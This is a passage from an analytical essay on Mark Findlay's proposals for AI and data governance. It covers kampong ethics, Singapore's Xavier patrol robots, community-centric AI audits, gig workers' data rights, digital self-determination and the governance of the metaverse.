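The village image can be criticised as nostalgic, especially as Singapore has few physical kampongs left. Findlay and Ong described a wave of nostalgia in the country since its fiftieth birthday. They also took the worldwide popularity of the Netflix drama *Squid Game* as a sign that other people shared the longing for a simpler past, which is slim evidence. They replied to the criticism that they wanted to help societies withstand future shocks, not "rewind history and live in the past", and insisted that their community was permeable and open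 to global influences.

This deals with the worry that a village would be closed to outsiders, but less well with selective memory. Villages can also be places of gossip and pressure to conform, and people celebrating their childhood may leave that out of their stories. Software that curates the stories could then pass the flattering version on to planners. Officials can also use the language of community, and Findlay and Ong ended the paper with a government minister's praise for "community ownership".

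### Who speaks for the community, and should it trust the system?

In September 2021 two robots called Xavier patrolled a Singapore housing estate and a shopping centre for three weeks. Each had seven cameras and looked for "undesirable social behaviour" such as smoking in prohibited areas or parking a bicycle badly. A passer-by in the shopping centre compared the robot to Robocop. Space Daily's *Singapore patrol robots stoke fears of surveillance state* describes one stopping in front of elderly residents watching a chess match and ordering them to keep a metre apart.

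If the authorities had wanted to place Xavier within the community, they would have had to decide whose views to seek. A resident with asthma might welcome a robot that catches smokers, while the chess spectators might want it gone. The most confident people are likely to dominate a meeting about it. Chew argues in *AI's Real Inequality Risk* that uneven trust in digital systems can entrench inequality across Southeast Asia. This suggests that the people who most need a voice may be the least likely to come forward. Some of these people, such as the migrant workers whose dormitories were hit hard by the pandemic, may not count as neighbours.

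Findlay and Wong answer that kampong ethics bridges divides and brings diverse communities into closer cooperation. That concerns relations between communities more than disagreements within one. A majority that agrees on surveillance could still mistreat the person it watches. Findlay could have used a better safeguard, the thick rule of law, which requires protection of human rights and a usable remedy. But human rights are a universal standard, so relying on them means softening the rejection of universal codes. The two ideas are compatible if communities may choose how to apply basic rights but may not abolish them. Without such a limit, kampong ethics offers minorities little protection.

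It is also unclear whether more trust would have improved the Xavier trial. A friendlier voice and a leaflet about the cameras might have calmed people without making the patrols any more justified. In *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, Carli and Najjar (2021) argue that researchers should ask how far, and for what purposes, people ought to trust robots, as well as how to inspire that trust. Findlay partly agreed, arguing in the essay about smiley faces that a reassuring appearance isn't enough. Findlay also wanted AI to serve a public good that benefits communities collectively. But Findlay still described the aim as building trust, and a community that studies a system carefully may have good reason to trust it less. Participation has to include the power to refuse, or it only prepares people for a decision that someone else has made.

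### Turning the idea into an audit

A year after Findlay's directorship ended, five researchers at the centre tried to give the community a more definite role. In *Auditing AI for Whom?*, Zhang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024) proposed community-centric audits of AI in Singapore as a way to rebuild public trust. An AI audit examines a system for faults such as bias. Auditors often concentrate on technical tests, but a community-centric audit would also consider what the people affected see as benefits and harms.

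The report bases its case partly on culture. Zhang and colleagues contrast Western regulation's focus on individual rights with Asian cultures that they say prioritise collective understandings of benefit and harm. This claim is bolder than the one in *Kampong Ethics*, which Wong also co-wrote, where "Asian" meant whatever sustains trust. It also makes the problem of minorities more pressing, because a system can benefit most people while badly harming a few.

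To find out whether such audits were feasible, the researchers held a roundtable in Singapore with experts who worked closely with AI technologies, AI governance or auditing. The participants raised several practical problems, including the difficulty of persuading local technology companies to have their products audited, but they were optimistic about the idea. Their optimism is some evidence that the audits are feasible, since they knew the work. But they were specialists discussing a plan, so the roundtable couldn't show whether residents would take part or whether an audit would change residents' minds.

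There is better evidence that ordinary people could do the job. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 participants to assess 13 scenarios in which governments used algorithms to help make decisions. The participants adjusted their assessments to the context rather than judging arbitrarily. Judging a written scenario is easier than investigating a real system, for which residents would need access to data and technical help. Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* recommends that technical experts work alongside people who have experienced a system's effects.

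The companies' reluctance is a more serious obstacle. Firms with something to hide can stay away from a voluntary audit, and those that take part may show auditors only their good practices, a risk Findlay warned of with AI Verify. An audit meant to rebuild trust can also reduce it, because honest auditors will sometimes find that a system is worse than people thought. If Xavier's auditors had concluded that the patrols humiliated elderly residents, publishing the finding would rightly have reduced trust in the robots. The audit would then have been useful only if someone had a duty to act on it.

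## How would people take part in governing their own data?

Audits usually involve a community after the system has been built. Findlay also wanted people to have a say over the data these systems use, and he began with drivers and couriers who find work through apps.

### Data that workers produce but cannot see

Findlay and Seah (2020) argued in *Data Imperialism* that platforms make money from these workers twice. A ride-hailing company takes a share of each fare. Its app also records where the driver went, how long the trip took and how the passenger rated it, and the company can use or sell those records. Such secondary data is a by-product of one service that a company reuses for another purpose, often without the data subject's knowledge. Some uses are fairly harmless, such as predicting traffic, while others target individuals.

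According to Findlay and Seah, workers lack the basic figures they would need to bargain over pay, and they don't know what happens to the data the app collects automatically. A courier who can't see average earnings per hour, counting unpaid waiting time, will struggle to show that pay has fallen. Research that Findlay and Seah cite found that Uber drivers did a great deal of unpaid work to check that the company had calculated their pay correctly.

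Their remedy was to make openness a condition of doing business:

1. A state agency licenses platforms. Data protection authorities first survey what personal data each platform produces automatically.
2. The platform and its workers settle guidelines for using that data. The agency approves the guidelines and can carry out random audits.
3. Software regularly tells workers what is happening to data about them, which Findlay and Seah call a data loop. Workers see their own records individually and wider trends only in aggregate, to protect other people's privacy. The agency teaches them how to use the information.
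4. A "negotiation table" mediates disputes, and the agency can intervene if mediation fails.

This is again enforced self-regulation, the model Findlay and Remolina proposed for pandemic data. One practical advantage is that nobody has to analyse the algorithm. A driver, for example, could learn that trip offers fell after a bad rating without seeing any code.

But knowing this doesn't give the driver anywhere else to work. Findlay and Seah accepted that information alone would not be enough, and wanted governments and labour organisations to secure workers a place in the process. They left the question of who would pay for the system to arbitration and did not test the model.

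They also thought that a return to organised bargaining risked being out of date, because unions had historically bargained over labour rather than data. But some of their own examples count against this, because the workers or their union acted without waiting for a platform to share anything. Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National airport near Washington coordinated their time on the apps to trigger higher prices. The German union IG Metall set up Fair Crowd Work, which rates working conditions on different platforms.

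In the two later papers with Mabel Choo, Findlay was more positive about what organised workers could do. Choo and Findlay (2021), in *Data Reuse and its Impacts on Digital Labour Platforms*, described organising as a way for gig workers to assert their own priorities for data, but thought it would not be enough without public awareness campaigns. *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024) develops a related proposal for gig workers, including drivers.

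Choo and Findlay had meant *Platform Workers, Data Dominion and Challenges to Work-life Quality* to give a snapshot of what workers thought about regulation. They relied on other people's accounts of workers' experiences, and concluded that workers knew too little about the trade in their data to have detailed views on regulating it. Even if so, a driver can know what would make the job better without understanding data markets, and interviews might have shown this. Choo and Findlay acknowledged that many of their proposals were "declaratory" and needed empirical modelling.

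### What is digital self-determination?

Digital self-determination (DSD) extends the argument from workers to everyone who produces data. In *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination*, Remolina and Findlay (2021) built the theory on older ideas of self-determination and asked what happens to the "self" in a data-driven society. They noted that people already used the term for very different policies, from treating data as property to opening it for the benefit of a community.

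In *12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination*, Findlay (2022) explained each word of the term. "Digital" refers to the spaces where people manage data. The "self" is more than a lone individual, because data is essentially messages between people and so always involves a relationship. "Determination" means informed choice, with data subjects and their communities as the "first line" of access, management and use.

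These choices are supposed to happen in a safe digital space, a setting for data exchange that is open to its participants and where they all owe duties of respect. A database well encrypted against hackers would still be unsafe if the people it described didn't know what it contained. In *Driving Digital Self-determination*, Findlay preferred "safe" to the Swiss government's term "trustworthy" because safety also depends on duties the participants have agreed to.

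Findlay set aside three better-known approaches. Treating data as property leads to fights over who owns it, because several people may have an interest in the same message. National sovereignty over data is hard to maintain because data crosses borders easily, and states that claim sovereignty also want the benefits of open exchange. Individual rights often require people to act, and people can't object to a use of their data that they don't know about.

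The point about rights is good, but it doesn't justify moving away from them, because a law could make the existing rights easier to exercise by requiring companies to tell people about each new use of their data. Findlay allowed digital self-determination (DSD) to run alongside data protection law, but warned that companies or individuals might then choose whichever rules suited them.

### One driver's trip records

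For example, a ride-hailing driver's app might record every route, fare and sudden stop. The platform wants to sell traffic patterns to the city and individual braking records to a motor insurer. The driver fears a higher premium and also wants to know how much time they spend waiting unpaid. The table shows who would decide under each approach, with data protection law modelled roughly on Europe's.

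| Question | Data ownership | Data protection law | DSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms? | The owner, by contract | The platform, within legal limits | The platform and the drivers, by negotiation |
| Can the driver stop the sale to the insurer? | Yes, unless the driver has signed the data away | Sometimes, depending on the platform's legal basis | Only if the agreed terms allow it |
| Who has to act first? | The driver, by refusing to sell | Often the driver, by asking or objecting | The platform, by informing the drivers |
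| Who settles a dispute? | A court | A regulator or court | The participants or a mediator, with the state in reserve |

Ownership may protect drivers less than it appears to, because the platform could make a transfer of ownership part of its standard terms, and a driver who needed work would probably accept. It is also unclear why the driver rather than the passenger should own a record of a journey to the passenger's home.

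Data protection law avoids the question of who owns the data but leaves more of the initiative with the company. Consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Verhulst (2023) notes in *Operationalizing digital self-determination* that the others include contract and legitimate interests. The platform may therefore not need the driver's agreement. Laws aimed at platform work can fill some of the gaps. Malaysia's gig-work act requires a human to review certain automated decisions, but the think tank ISIS Malaysia says it does not create a full system of transparency and data protection for algorithmic management.

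Under DSD, the platform would have to start the discussion. In Findlay's action plan, the participants with the most power over the data identify everyone with an interest in it, keep a register of them and record how each one was informed. The parties agree on contacts and deadlines for replies, and may appoint a data steward to check that everyone keeps to the arrangement. The drivers might agree to share combined traffic data with the city, refuse to share data with the insurer and ask for a monthly statement of waiting time.

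Finding someone to speak for the drivers is difficult. Tan and Gong (2024), in *Algorithmic Management and Societal Relations*, found that management by software isolates app-based drivers in Southeast Asia from managers, clients and one another. Drivers may also disagree. A careful driver might want the insurer to see the braking records and offer a discount, which would make everyone who withheld theirs look reckless. Participants can help maintain the register, but the platform manages it, so the party with the most to lose from a broad list has the most influence over who is on it.

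Findlay recognised part of this problem in 2024, writing in the International Network on Digital Self-Determination's *Exploring Use Cases and Integrating Digital Self-Determination with Data Governance* that DSD will not work if people refuse to come together, cannot develop trust, or will not move beyond self-interest. It will also fail where many data subjects compete for control or their interests are too tangled to negotiate. The records of thousands of drivers and their passengers may well fit this last case, so the group whose problems started the argument could be one of the hardest to help with DSD.

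### Why would a platform agree?

Findlay calls DSD "constitutional self-regulation", an odd label from someone who thought companies should not be left to write and check their own rules. The 12 answers don't define the term, but Findlay and Seah wrote in *Data Imperialism* that self-regulation did not mean an ungoverned market. Participants might have to follow "external constitutional norms", and the process had to be participatory, transparent and accountable. The difference is probably that a company writes an ethics code alone, whereas in DSD the data subjects share the power to set the terms.

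That is a real difference as long as the data subjects can say no. A constitution restrains a government because courts or voters can enforce it. In the 2020 model, a platform that refused to cooperate would presumably have risked its licence. By February 2022 Findlay was describing DSD as internal and consensual, an alternative to outside command and control. The later action plan gave the state a role again, monitoring compliance and strengthening safe spaces if necessary, but it specified no penalty. Findlay also accepted that DSD might only tell people where their data is. In that case, a driver could be told about the sale to the insurer but be unable to prevent it.

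Without a penalty, the platform needs another incentive. Findlay suggested that data subjects who trust a company may confirm that their data is accurate and share more of it. This could appeal to a bank that wants a new customer's records from a rival, since it needs the customer's cooperation. A ride-hailing platform has much less to gain because it already collects the driver's location directly. In the 2024 post, Findlay also argued that reputation is a valuable commodity and that trust makes data exchange more profitable. But Findlay had found reputation too weak an incentive when companies relied on it to support their ethics codes.

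Findlay's boldest claim is that the benefits of freer access will outweigh the costs of DSD. Findlay supports this with an analogy to compulsory patent licensing, in which a state allows others to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, normally for a fee. According to Findlay, this invigorated and diversified markets enough to outweigh the initial loss to patent holders. Findlay gives no figures for patents or data.

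Even if Findlay is right about patents, patent holders cannot refuse compulsory licensing, whereas DSD is meant to be consensual. The comparison also relies on gains across a whole market, while a company acts on its own gains. Suppose DSD cost a platform $2 million a year in staff, software and lost data sales, and drivers and new competitors gained $5 million. Society would be $3 million better off, but the platform would still lose $2 million by taking part. If anything, the analogy supports the licensing regime of 2020, under which the platform would have had no choice.

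### Verhulst's version, and whether data is the right thing to control

Stefaan Verhulst, a researcher at New York University's GovLab, has developed DSD with more attention to existing institutions. Verhulst defines it as respecting and enforcing people's "agency, rights, interests, preferences, and expectations" throughout the data's life, to the benefit of all parties. This definition keeps the rights to which Findlay gave less emphasis. Marcucci and Verhulst likewise present DSD as a complement to approaches based on consent, ownership and sovereignty, and want it to address the limits of those approaches.

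Findlay and Verhulst both reject private ownership of data, but for different reasons. Findlay worried about endless disputes, while Verhulst argues that data is a public good, partly because nobody can be excluded from it. It is hard to accept that this is true today, since companies exclude people from data every day, as Verhulst himself complains. He does show that sharing data needn't use it up, which is a reason to share it more widely but doesn't settle who should decide.

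Verhulst is clearer about enforcement. He notes that self-regulation has well-established weaknesses and that enforcing DSD will need special attention. The proposed tools include codes of conduct with a monitoring body that can punish members, and data intermediaries that negotiate for people with little power. He also hopes that DSD will reduce the need for dominant intermediaries, which is compatible with creating new ones only if someone keeps them neutral. He looks to regulation for that.

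Both versions are open to the objection that control over data describes autonomy poorly. Verhulst calls control over how data represents a person fundamentally a matter of agency and liberty. But a driver could control every trip record and still have to accept whatever fare the app offered because the rent was due. A driver with savings and another job offer could refuse the fare, and would be freer even without control over any data. The problem is clearer in Verhulst's own example of a refugee camp in Malawi, where the United Nations refugee agency used fingerprints, iris scans and facial scans to give people access to food rations. A hungry person can't freely choose whether to have an iris scan, however well someone explains it.

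Part of this objection does not apply to Findlay's idea of the relational self, in which autonomy never meant sole control. But if autonomy depends on relationships, then pay, dismissal and the chance of finding other work matter at least as much as data. Managing data also takes time that many people would rather spend on something else. Findlay conceded that people are often content with their data arrangements, and wondered whether awareness campaigns might create unnecessary "data paranoias".

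### What the use cases have found

The International Network on Digital Self-Determination tries to apply the idea in particular settings. Its core partners include Findlay and officials from the Swiss foreign ministry. The network launched officially at Davos in January 2024. Between August and December that year, it announced six use cases on its blog, *Empowering Our Digital Journey*, covering migrants, open finance, mobile money, education, tourism and disability.

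Findlay's post of February 2024 is the most informative account and is candid about what went wrong. Representatives of financial institutions could see possible advantages in DSD, but talked about fitting it into their existing internal rules rather than about benefits to customers. No organisation represented customers, so they faced the big banks as individuals. Migrants would need help from charities or international bodies even to enter negotiations. In the disability case, the discussion soon turned from data control to getting big technology companies to make products that met the participants' needs, which mattered more to them.

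These observations are useful, especially the one about disability, which supports the objection that data may not be the main thing people want to control. But they are reports of discussions, and Findlay gave no measurements of whether anyone gained more control or trusted an institution more afterwards. The post still cites trade-offs in open banking as evidence that opposed parties can agree, which is more optimistic than its own account of the finance discussions.

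The education case remained a proposal. Findlay suggested that when schools introduce AI-assisted learning, students should negotiate with teachers over the data it produces, and teachers should do the same with administrators. Findlay insisted that adults must not exclude students on the grounds that they lack the capacity to take part, but did not say what should happen if students vote to stop using the software.

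A tourism project in Lucerne is also still at the planning stage. It aims to manage crowds while respecting visitors' control over their data, according to the International Network on Digital Self-Determination's *New Use Case*.

GovLab's Data Assembly in New York comes closer to a trial. In 2020 it brought policymakers, data specialists and community members together to discuss the conditions for reusing data. Verhulst reports that participants came to understand how others saw the risks and benefits, and concludes that assemblies can help secure informed public consent. This is evidence that people can deliberate about data, but not that powerful companies will accept the result.

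More recent work has concentrated on guidance. *A Roadmap for Digital Self-Determination in Data Spaces*, by Verhulst, Adam Zable and colleagues, covers how to build DSD into the governance of Swiss data spaces. In March 2026, Verhulst and Zable followed it with a facilitator's guide to obtaining a social licence (the acceptance of the people affected) for reusing data.

### From data to a "new law" for virtual worlds

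Findlay included DSD in two books in 2023. *AI and Big Data: Disruptive Regulation*, written with Seah and Wong, connected it to the earlier work on ethics, trust and platform labour. Findlay also edited the *Elgar Companion to Regulating AI and Big Data in Emerging Economies* with Li Min Ong and Zhang Wenxi. DSD's dismissal of sovereignty is harder to defend in emerging economies. A government whose citizens' data flows mainly to foreign companies may have few ways to make those companies negotiate other than controlling access to the national market.

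In *Governing the Metaverse*, Findlay (2025) moved further from existing law. The metaverse usually means shared virtual worlds where people meet, play and trade, though Findlay discusses digital space more broadly. Findlay argues that governments cannot simply copy the laws and markets of "realspace" into virtual spaces, and that virtual space should not become an outpost for private property. Findlay proposes a "new law" that would draw on DSD and collaborative governance and help communities to change rather than enforce the status quo. In the follow-up collection *Governing Virtual Wonderland* (Findlay, Halim and Schönborn, 2026), young contributors ask who decides what is possible in virtual worlds, with *Alice in Wonderland* as a guiding metaphor.

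The legal scholar Oren Perez welcomed the ambition of *Governing the Metaverse*, but in *The Metaverse Is Not a Place Apart* (2026) he argues that Findlay does not develop an adequate theory of either "the metaverse" or "new law". Perez says the book depends on a division between real and virtual space that its own analysis repeatedly undermines. Digital worlds rely on physical infrastructure, company platforms and outside legal institutions, and they can harm people offline. Perez therefore thinks the task is to govern a single mixed order in which law, code, platform rules and public oversight constantly affect one another and none fully controls the others.

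The residents of a virtual town might agree that nobody may remove another resident's house. If the company that runs the town then goes bankrupt and a creditor wants to shut down the servers, an insolvency court will probably decide what happens to the houses, even if the rule is fair and everyone in the town respects it. A theory of new law has to explain what force the rule has in that court, and Perez finds no adequate account of this kind of authority in the book.

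Findlay does not appear to have published a reply. In an endorsement for Edward Elgar's *Research Handbook of Metaverse and Law*, Findlay differed sharply from Perez, writing that the collapse of time and space "forever disrupts notions like sovereignty, jurisdiction, and dominion". Findlay's earlier work on DSD is easier to reconcile with Perez's position. In 2022, Findlay suggested that outside agencies might police the boundaries of safe digital spaces and the movement of data between the virtual and actual worlds. An agency can do that only if it has authority in the physical world over the companies that own the servers.
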